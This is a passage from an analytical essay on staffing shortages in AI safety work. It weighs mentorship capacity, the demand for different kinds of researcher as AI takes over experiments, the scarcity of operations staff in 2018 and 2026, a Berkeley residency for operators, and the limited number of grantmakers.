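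Relying on recommendations gives people who already know someone in the field a large advantage. A researcher who has never worked with a trusted colleague can't get a useful recommendation, and without one she may not get the chance to work with anybody. A fellowship can help her, because a mentor sees her work for months.

Interviewees disagreed about how long it takes to assess a researcher. Some thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people but would produce less research. When Open Philanthropy tried out generalist researchers in 2018, its hiring committee mostly needed about two months to judge them, which suggests four weeks would be too short for open-ended work.

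Some larger organisations had enough senior staff to supervise new hires but couldn't hire because internal rules limited how many people each team could employ. Adding senior researchers to the field would not ease that kind of shortage.

Kidd still regards mentorship as the main bottleneck in AI safety, but some of his own figures complicate this. He said that 100 to 150 mentors had met MATS's standard without getting a place, and that he had passed their names to other programmes. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* reports that applications were growing 2.2-fold a year from mentors and 1.8-fold from would-be trainees, while the number of people working in AI safety research grew only 1.25-fold. Over two years at these rates, mentor applications would grow nearly fivefold, while the research workforce would grow by about 56%.

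If the number of willing mentors is growing faster than the number of applicants, a lack of mentors probably isn't what limits the fellowships. The most likely explanation is that mentoring a trainee for a few months demands much less than supervising an employee for years, so a senior researcher may be happy to do the first but have no capacity for the second. MATS has also become better known, which would attract more applications even if the number of capable mentors stayed the same.

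Kidd concludes from the same figures that the field most needs founders and training programmes, since these create places for many people at once. He acknowledges his obvious interest in this conclusion, as he runs such a programme. A new organisation would help with supervision only if it brought in senior people from outside the field or made better use of those already in it. Hiring them from other safety organisations would mostly move places from one organisation to another.

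### If AI runs the experiments

In late 2025 employers still preferred Iterators for technical research. But most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine work of running experiments. MATS thought that training people to set agendas might already do more good than training more people to work on existing ones, quite a change from its advice in 2024.

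A hypothetical team shows why employers might expect this. Its one Connector has 30 ideas worth testing each year, and its five Iterators can each test four, so the team tests 20. A sixth Iterator would raise this to 24, while a second Connector would only add to the ideas left untested. If AI made each Iterator three times as fast, the five could test 60 ideas a year, but the Connector would still have only 30. The team would then gain nothing from a sixth Iterator but could run up to 30 more tests with a second Connector.

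The change might take longer than two years, however, because teams have backlogs of untested ideas. If this team has a backlog of 100, it can test its 30 new ideas each year and another 30 from the backlog, so the backlog will last more than three years. In 2024 the interviewees' teams had large backlogs, although the ideas still waiting are probably not the best ones.

In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd gives another reason to develop new agendas now. Some research plans would take people decades. If AI systems can eventually do most of the work, they might finish these plans much sooner, but only if someone has developed the plans far enough to hand over. Kidd acknowledges that a strong camp thinks this can't work, because any AI capable of useful safety research would already be dangerous.

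Both arguments depend on AI improving faster at running experiments than at choosing them. In mid-2026, Anthropic thought Claude was still much weaker at choosing goals than at writing code, which gives this some support. But if AI learns to propose good experiments too, Connectors could lose the same advantage that Iterators are losing.

The Connectors employers will want may also differ from those many applicants hope to become. When a reader asked about the forecasts, MATS said that laboratories were looking for something between a Connector and an Iterator, or at least for Iterators with exceptional research taste. Such a person could come up with an original question and then test it. A theorist who needs other people to run every experiment might still struggle to find a job.

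Amplifiers face a less dramatic change. MATS expected demand for them to grow as the field expanded, especially for people who can coordinate projects between organisations or make technical results usable by governments. A team that works with AI systems may also need more management than other teams with the same headcount, because someone has to decide the purpose of the extra experiments.

### How far to trust the forecasts

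The same reader had asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 report held up. MATS had not done so formally, but it thought the three types still made sense, the emphasis was shifting, and its predictions were "directionally correct, but subject to change".

This is weaker support than it sounds, because the 2024 report made few predictions. Interviewees gave MATS inconsistent answers about future needs, and the report warned that its priorities held only for the present. It did say that nearly every organisation expected to benefit from Amplifiers as it grew. That seems to have been right, since Kidd later still called Amplifiers the main need of organisations with 10 to 30 staff. But he helped to write both reports and relied on much the same contacts, so his agreement with the earlier report is only weak evidence that it was right.

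Hiring managers know which work is piling up today and which employees they would hate to lose. They are less able to predict how quickly AI will take over experiments, because that depends on technical progress that specialists disagree about. Some of the people predicting a greater need for Connectors may also be Connectors, and so be inclined to think that ideas like theirs will matter more.

Even an accurate forecast of which researchers will be most valuable might not lead to jobs. The head of a small organisation could believe that Connectors will soon be the most valuable researchers in the field and still not hire one, because she plans to pursue her own agenda. The reader who asked about the 2024 report worried that people would train as Connectors or Amplifiers and find that the jobs never appeared.

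To test the forecast properly, MATS could ask the same organisations at the end of 2027 how many people of each type they had hired and how hard each search had been. It would also need to count the organisations that new Connectors had founded, since no employer's hiring plans would have included those jobs. MATS has suggested looking again in two years, but it hasn't said what result would show that the forecast was wrong.

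Starting as an Iterator partly protects a researcher against a mistaken forecast. She can get a job that is in demand now, running other people's experiments, and develop her own ideas later, since yams and colleagues found that experienced Iterators often do well in jobs meant for Connectors. Starting as a Connector is riskier because she may spend years without results that would persuade an employer. But the Iterator route works only if employers keep hiring inexperienced Iterators, and they expect to need fewer juniors.

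## Operators: the shortages of 2018 and 2026

People in the field have twice named operators as one of the scarcest kinds of worker. The first time was in March 2018, when 80,000 Hours published *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* (Todd and Duda, 2018). The article counted operations management among the highest-impact roles in the effective altruism and existential-risk communities.

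Leaders seemed to agree. In 80,000 Hours' surveys, their votes for operations rose from 23 in 2017 to 41 in June 2018, the most for any skill. The total number of votes rose by about 16%, which explains little of the 78% rise for operations. 80,000 Hours called the result consistent with its article, but the leaders had had three months to read it before they answered, so it may have prompted some of their votes, especially those about the movement as a whole.

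### Why operators were scarce in 2018

Part of the reason was growth. A team of five can usually get by with few systems but a team of 30 can't, and many organisations were growing from one size to the other as new funding arrived. Suppose a team of five needs no full-time operator and a team of 30 needs three. If ten organisations grow this way at the same time, they will want to fill 30 new operations jobs within a year or two.

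Few people in a movement full of philosophers and programmers were ready to take these jobs. The work also brought little recognition. 80,000 Hours' *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, the current version of the 2018 article, adds that colleagues take operations for granted when it goes well and notice it when something breaks. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, thought that people who were good at operations rarely realised how few others were. Caitlin Elizondo of the Centre for Effective Altruism suggested that this was because people grow up learning how their academic skills compare with their classmates', but rarely how their ability to organise things does.

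Low pay made the shortage worse at research centres inside universities, which had to follow the university's salary scales. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge pointed out that a good project manager could earn more in business. The underpayment that Naik had suspected in 2014 was partly responsible for the shortage at these centres, but their directors had little power to correct it. 80,000 Hours wanted higher salaries for operations staff generally.

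Managers who had hired operators valued them highly. Kyle Scott of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative put the value of a good junior hire at $300,000 and a good senior one at $5 million, using the question from the leaders' survey. Snyder-Beattie, who then managed operations staff at FHI, said a typical project manager there raised about $1 million in grants a year. These figures may overstate operators' value, because both men depended on such people and someone else at FHI might have raised part of the money.

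MIRI's researchers spent over 95% of their working time on research, which 80,000 Hours credits to the operations team. If ten researchers would otherwise lose a fifth of their time to broken internet, travel bookings and expense forms, raising their research time from 80% to 95% gains the equivalent of one and a half researchers. An operator who achieved this alone would add more research time than an eleventh researcher.

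80,000 Hours thought that hiring from ordinary companies worked for accounting and legal advice but usually failed for other operations jobs. It had found that people with little interest in effective altruism were much more likely to leave. They also struggled with decisions that depended on an organisation's values, such as how much legal risk to take over a visa, and with colleagues who expected a rough estimate of impact for every proposal. Some of the people 80,000 Hours interviewed put less weight on these problems than it did. Most of the interviewees worked or had worked at these organisations, so few could describe the problems as an outsider.

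### How the shortage eased and returned

The shortage had eased only slightly by the 2019 leaders' survey. Operations made up 8.9% of leaders' answers about their own organisations, down from about 10.9% in 2018, and came just behind generalist research. The change was clearer in their answers about the movement as a whole, where operations had been second only to policy in 2018, but in 2019 leaders most often named policy expertise and management.

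80,000 Hours later added a note to its article to say that several hiring rounds had succeeded, fewer posts were open and competition for them had increased. It attributed this to more people in the movement becoming interested in operations, partly because of the article, and to employers finding it easier to fill the jobs with people from outside. The second cause is hard to reconcile with the article's warning about outsiders. Either organisations had learned to make use of outsiders, or this had never been as hard as 80,000 Hours thought.

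One recruiter, who had hired for two fully remote organisations, had never noticed a shortage. In 2018 a search typically produced at least 50 applications worth reading and two or three highly skilled candidates. By early 2022 it produced more than 100 applications and about ten such candidates. The recruiter suspected that the organisations struggling to hire required people to live in San Francisco or Oxford for fairly low pay. If that is right, the 2018 shortage was partly of people willing to move.

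By then, operations staff had become harder to find again elsewhere. Someone who worked on hiring at Open Philanthropy had received more requests for operations referrals over the past year than for any other kind of role, and could easily name ten organisations that were struggling. A staff member at 80,000 Hours also thought the bottleneck had probably worsened after easing by early 2020. Funding had grown quickly in 2021 and 2022, so organisations were expanding as they had before 2018.

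Even then, the need varied by job. An operator who had spent two years at an AI research centre in Berkeley rated it from 0 to 10, giving 9 to personal assistants and chiefs of staff, 8 to managers, 7 to chief operating officers and project managers, and 5 to junior project staff. These ratings were one person's impression, but later evidence from AI safety also points to a shortage mostly above the junior level.

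### The claim of April 2026

In April 2026, staff at Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace in Berkeley, said that a shortage of "generalists" was the field's binding constraint. They meant programme managers, field-builders, recruiters, chiefs of staff, founders and others who carry out non-research projects.

They counted about 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and about seven other fellowships, which they expected to train about 300. The estimate for research fellowships is partly an extrapolation from data that end in late 2024. The other seven cover much more than operations. Two prepare people for policy jobs, two support founders, one trains journalists and one trains other communicators. Only Pathfinder is for organisers of university groups, and most of its fellows still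 plan to become researchers. The staff estimated that existing programmes produce only 5 to 10 field-builders a year who find jobs.

The field trains few operators, but these counts don't establish that it trains too few. The same staff estimate that a few thousand people in AI safety do research and a few hundred do other work, a ratio of roughly ten to one. The fellowships train about seven or eight researchers for every person they train for other work, which would be about right if the field needed to keep its present proportions. Operators can also learn much of their work in ordinary jobs, as accountants do, but few ordinary jobs teach people to test whether an AI model is deceptive.

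The stronger evidence comes from hiring. According to the staff, a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract between zero and five qualified applicants despite hundreds of applications. They base this on their own hiring, conversations with about 30 senior people and anecdotes from organisations they know. They didn't name the organisations because they hadn't asked permission, so outsiders can't check how typical these searches were.

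The staff also used the article to announce the Generator Residency, their own training programme for operators. This gives them an interest in describing a shortage that training can fix, rather than one that higher pay or different hiring criteria could fix. It doesn't make them wrong, since people who see a shortage have good reason to start such a programme.

The number of qualified applicants depends heavily on what "qualified" means. When Anthropic looked for research managers, its staff required general competence, strong commitment to the mission and meaningful knowledge of AI safety. Suppose a post attracts 300 applicants, of whom one in five is competent enough, one in five is committed enough and one in ten knows the field. If these traits are independent, only about one applicant has all three. If the employer were willing to teach the new hire about AI safety, 12 would qualify.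 In practice, committed people are more likely to know the field, so the difference would be smaller, but dropping one condition could still turn a shortage into a reasonable shortlist.

The staff said they were making no strong claim about whether operators have more impact than researchers, but they called operators the tighter bottleneck on turning money and ideas into impact. This implies that another good operator would add more than another good researcher, at least for now. They thought the returns from new researchers were falling, especially outside the top 10%, and that AI might automate research before most other work. They also expected much more money for AI safety within two to three years.

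80,000 Hours has reported supporting evidence from two surveys of AI safety employers, one of its own and one by a grantmaker. Employers struggled most to hire chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations and senior managers of programmes or people. These categories are narrower than "generalists", and nearly all are senior.

### Whether outsiders need weeks or months

Much of the argument about outsiders depends on the distinction between "hard" and "soft" operations. Hard operations includes finance, law, human resources and similar work, where professional expertise matters most. Soft operations includes work such as managing programmes and finding talent, which regularly requires judging what the field needs. The April article accepted that experienced professionals who know little about AI safety can usually do hard operations.

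Suppose a programme manager has 30 places at a workshop and 200 applicants. She books the venue and keeps to the budget as she would for any other workshop, but she also has to choose between a well-known professor who doubts that AI is dangerous and an enthusiastic student who wants to start a university group. The right choice depends on whom the workshop is meant to influence and what the field already has, so someone new to the field could organise the workshop well but invite the wrong people.

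A reader who does soft operations at a think tank covering dozens of subjects thought the April article put too much weight on knowledge of AI safety. This reader argued that a really good manager can learn enough about any new field in two or three weeks, while managing people and projects is much harder to teach. Another reader compared the job to overseeing a training course, where the manager hires an expert to write the content and can run the schedule, staff and budget without knowing the subject as well as the expert does.

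One of the April authors replied that newcomers to AI safety often start with very mistaken ideas about its priorities. In the author's experience, learning enough to do the central work can take months, and people often never manage it. A program manager at a small organisation makes important strategic choices almost every week, so a newcomer in that role starts making mistakes before they have learned enough.

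An employer would spend far more time on training under the longer estimate. If a founder spends five hours a week teaching a newcomer, three weeks of teaching takes 15 hours and six months takes 130. If half the newcomers also fail to learn enough in those six months, the founder spends 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, for each one who succeeds. A small organisation could easily spare 15 hours but might sensibly refuse to spend 260.

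Several participants in interviews published in spring 2026 thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks for most operations jobs, while professional judgement takes years to develop. At least one such hire, a senior person with no AI safety experience, learned quickly in a job dealing with outside institutions and made the organisation much more effective. A former head of a small AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted that this was typical. He thought outsiders would need a great deal of individual mentoring, and that people who believed otherwise probably had low standards. He would hire an outsider as an accountant, but worried about later having to promote that person into a job that involved strategy.

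Both sides may be right about different employers. An event manager at a large organisation can leave the guest list to someone else, but an organisation with five staff may have nobody else to do it. 80,000 Hours says employers usually require less knowledge of AI safety for well-defined jobs, such as setting up a human resources system. It also says requirements are higher at organisations with a detailed view of AI's future, such as MIRI, than at those with less of a shared view, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

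The same disagreement arises over field-builders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the 2026 review of hiring, claims that almost no group outside the AI safety community has field-building experience, except perhaps community builders in effective altruism. Its author moved into AI safety from effective altruism, found the change slow and difficult, and credited a six-month fellowship with making it possible.

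One reader found the claim astonishing. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation founded more than 130 years ago, has chapters in every state and around four million members. Labour, religious, health and voter-registration movements have also employed organisers for decades. The author had said, in reply to an earlier objection, that such people exist but are hard to find because they share no job title or professional community. That may inconvenience recruiters, but it isn't much evidence of a shortage. An AI safety organisation could, for example, write to the Sierra Club's former chapter organisers.

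A Sierra Club organiser would know how to recruit volunteers, keep them and settle quarrels between them, but not which AI safety organisations do good work or which skills they lack. She might therefore be excellent at building a network of local groups, provided someone else chose what to teach in them. Advising donors would be a poor place for her to start. An employer who wants one person to do all of this will find few candidates outside the community, partly because of how the employer has defined the job.

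### A shortage of experienced people

The spring interviews also suggest that the shortage differs greatly between employers. Two people who were trying to move into AI safety contacted about 20 organisations and analysed seven interviews and one written reply. One interview was a follow-up, so the study may not cover eight separate organisations. The interviewers acknowledge that their own job searches made them inclined to see a gap. Most participants worked in field-building or governance, so the study provides little evidence about technical organisations.

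One leader of a small research organisation had recently filled an operations post through a referral and had no serious shortage. A participant who matched people with jobs across many employers said that about half of the AI safety posts they filled each year were related to operations. Referrals probably explain why these accounts differ, since a director whose friends know a good operator may never notice a shortage that is severe for organisations with fewer connections.

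Participants said there were plenty of motivated junior applicants but too few people with years of experience in management, communications or policy. The participant who had hired the most people found that experience at other nonprofits was the best sign of a good operations hire, better than experience in AI safety or business, perhaps because all nonprofits deal with donors, legal reporting and uncertain funding.

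Some organisations had also failed to keep what experienced staff knew. One participant had joined a six-year-old organisation with no written record of how it had made its decisions, so they had to track down former employees to find out. When an operator leaves such an organisation, much of the value of their work is lost, and the next operator has to start over. Better records might therefore ease the shortage of experienced operators almost as much as finding more of them would.

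Job advertisements show what employers want from senior people. The analysis of 3,654 postings on the 80,000 Hours job board included 349 leadership jobs at 142 organisations. The analyst identified these jobs by words such as "head", "director" and "chief" in their titles.

| Main skill | Leadership postings | All postings |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 52.4% | 14% |
| Operations | 35.5% | 19.2% |
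| Policy | 33.8% | 24.4% |
| Strategy | 27.2% | 12.2% (since June 2024) |
| Research | 8.6% | 43% |
| Information security | 6% | 18.7% |
| Software engineering | 2.9% | 20.7% |

Research is the most common requirement overall but one of the least common for leadership posts. The figures for operations are somewhat too high, because the job board didn't separate strategy from operations until mid-2024. The labels also leave out secondary skills, and when an organisation promotes its best researcher to director, it never advertises the post, so the postings can't show how many leaders come from research.

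Such promotions seem common. The analyst believes that a large share of AI safety nonprofit leaders are current or former researchers, though nobody has counted them. Some lead very well. Others may have taken the job out of duty after a long search for a manager, which hides the shortage because the job looks filled from outside.

Employers who can't find experienced people who share their aims often train junior staff instead. An expert told 80,000 Hours they would accept a candidate with several years' less management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy, for example by planning a budget on the assumption that advanced AI will arrive soon. Bourgon described the same route in 2018, saying good junior operations staff can "eat their boss's job". This works only if the boss has time to teach them, and bosses at growing organisations probably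 have little time.

### What the shortage looks like to an applicant

Some people with useful skills can't find paid work in AI safety. Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, describes spending six months trying to move from freelance web design into AI safety. She redesigned part of one organisation's website and all of another's for free, took courses, attended events and treated her paid work like a side project. Advisers told her that the field needed her skills. By June she had some promising leads but no contract.

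A reader thought that if demand were really so large, nobody would have to work unpaid for months to get a job, and suggested saying that the field lacks "highly skilled generalists". This is fair criticism of the slogan, but Marais's case is weak evidence about the senior jobs that employers find hardest to fill, which didn't include web design. "Generalist" is a confusing label for someone who specialises in websites, and a web designer who hears that generalists are scarce could easily take half a year to find out that the shortage doesn't apply to her work.

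A hiring manager replied that he didn't know how to advertise for highly skilled people. If he put "senior" in the title, talented young people might not apply. If he asked for a "highly skilled generalist", he would mostly be testing applicants' confidence. Asking people he trusted for names worked better, but then he wouldn't find anybody outside his circle. When hiring works this way, an employer can be short of staff while someone who could do the job can't find an opening.

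Another reader of Marais suggested splitting some of the work into short paid projects, such as writing a communications plan or improving a hiring process. An organisation would learn whether an outsider could do the work before offering a permanent job, and the outsider would get paid while learning about the field. These projects would also give better evidence than anyone now has on whether that learning takes weeks or months.

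### The Generator Residency

The April authors' own remedy was a programme that ran in Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August 2026. The organisers had planned for 15 to 30 places. About 1,500 people applied and 27 took part, just under 2% of applicants. They received funding, office space and advice from people who already ran projects at AI safety organisations. They wrote proposals in the first weeks, then carried them out alone or in groups.

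The number of applicants suggests that many people want this kind of work, though it doesn't show how many would be good at it. The organisers filled nearly all their planned places, while some governance fellowships had left places empty. This is some evidence that there are more promising beginners than the small number of qualified applicants for each job would suggest.

By the end of the summer the residents had projects to show, including the workshop for experienced professionals and the shared directory of candidates, and some residents can continue their projects for another three months. It will take longer to establish whether the programme produces operators whom employers want. The organisers hope that most residents who are looking for a job will find a full-time one at a suitable organisation by August 2027, 12 months after the programme's end. If all 27 looked for jobs and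 just over half found them, that would be 14 people, more than the 5 to 10 field-builders the organisers thought existing programmes produced in a year. Some of the 14 might have found jobs anyway, and comparing the residents with applicants whom the organisers narrowly rejected would help to show how many.

The residency also fits the shortage imperfectly. In April, its proponents wanted it to train ambitious junior people, but other evidence suggests that senior people are scarcer. Three months can teach somebody a lot about AI safety but can't replace ten years of managing staff. Many experienced people can't leave their families and jobs to spend a summer in Berkeley. The residents' three-day workshop for such people may do more to ease the shortage of senior people than the residency itself, if three days are enough to get them started.

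### Leaders and founders

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* attributes part of the shortage of leaders to how the field rewards people. In most companies, the chief executive has higher pay and status than the specialists. In AI safety, a researcher who founds an organisation may gain neither, while taking on more risk and responsibility. Most organisers of university groups aim for research, because they usually study computer science and technical jobs tend to pay better than field-building.

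These rewards matter less to someone who would never have been a researcher. An operator who becomes a director usually gets a raise, as she would elsewhere. But the research fellowships bring most newcomers into the field, so many potential leaders could choose research instead. Higher pay for leaders might persuade some of them to lead, and could also attract experienced managers from outside. One critic suggested finding out how much AI safety organisations spend on each kind of role. If employers really can't find operators, they should now be offering higher pay than they did a few years ago, unless their funders won't allow it.

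The evidence for a shortage of founders is much weaker than for a shortage of senior operators. In the 2018 leaders' survey, founders' and entrepreneurs' skills received 9 votes for leaders' own organisations and 14 for the movement, far fewer than operations in both cases. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites only anecdotes and arguments for a shortage of founders in AI safety. Its author guesses that people start a few tens of AI safety organisations each year and that perhaps only a few of these achieve much.

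Incubators, which help people start organisations, could provide better evidence. If they regularly turned away good founders for lack of places, the field would need more incubators or funding, whereas if places stayed empty, it would need more founders. The review's author knew of no incubator that had published anything about a shortage. Incubators and funders also want people with credibility, which most people in AI safety earn by doing research, so some good potential founders may never apply.

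### Grantmakers

A shortage of grantmakers can hold back every other kind of work. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and together give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He said they were so short of time that they often passed up promising opportunities. Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving likewise wrote that when the organization isn't doing something people want, it's often because its staff haven't had time to think about it.

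The amount of money may soon grow much faster than the number of grantmakers. 80,000 Hours reports that some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on the risks of AI in the coming years. If 60 grantmakers gave away $300 million a year, each would be responsible for $5 million. If the same 60 gave away $4 billion a year, or $20 billion over five years, each would be responsible for about $67 million a year. They could manage that by making larger grants to organisations they already trust, but new founders would then find it even harder to get a hearing, a difficulty Alfrink complained about in 2019.

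People disagree about how much experience a grantmaker needs. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the career-advice organisations 80,000 Hours and Probably Good see grantmaking as a job to move into after becoming an expert in something else. But Coefficient Giving gave Hazell his first full-time job in AI safety just after graduate school, and Mendel thought that even junior grantmakers could help develop Coefficient Giving's technical strategy. One grantmaker told the review's author that a reason to hire young people is that experienced people are often too valuable in their current jobs to move.

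Hiring more grantmakers quickly may also be difficult. Longview Philanthropy, a smaller funder, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in the same time. The review's author suspects that faster growth would make their decisions worse, though neither funder has said so. If Hazell's estimate is right, the six grantmakers Longview added make up 10 to 20% of the world total.
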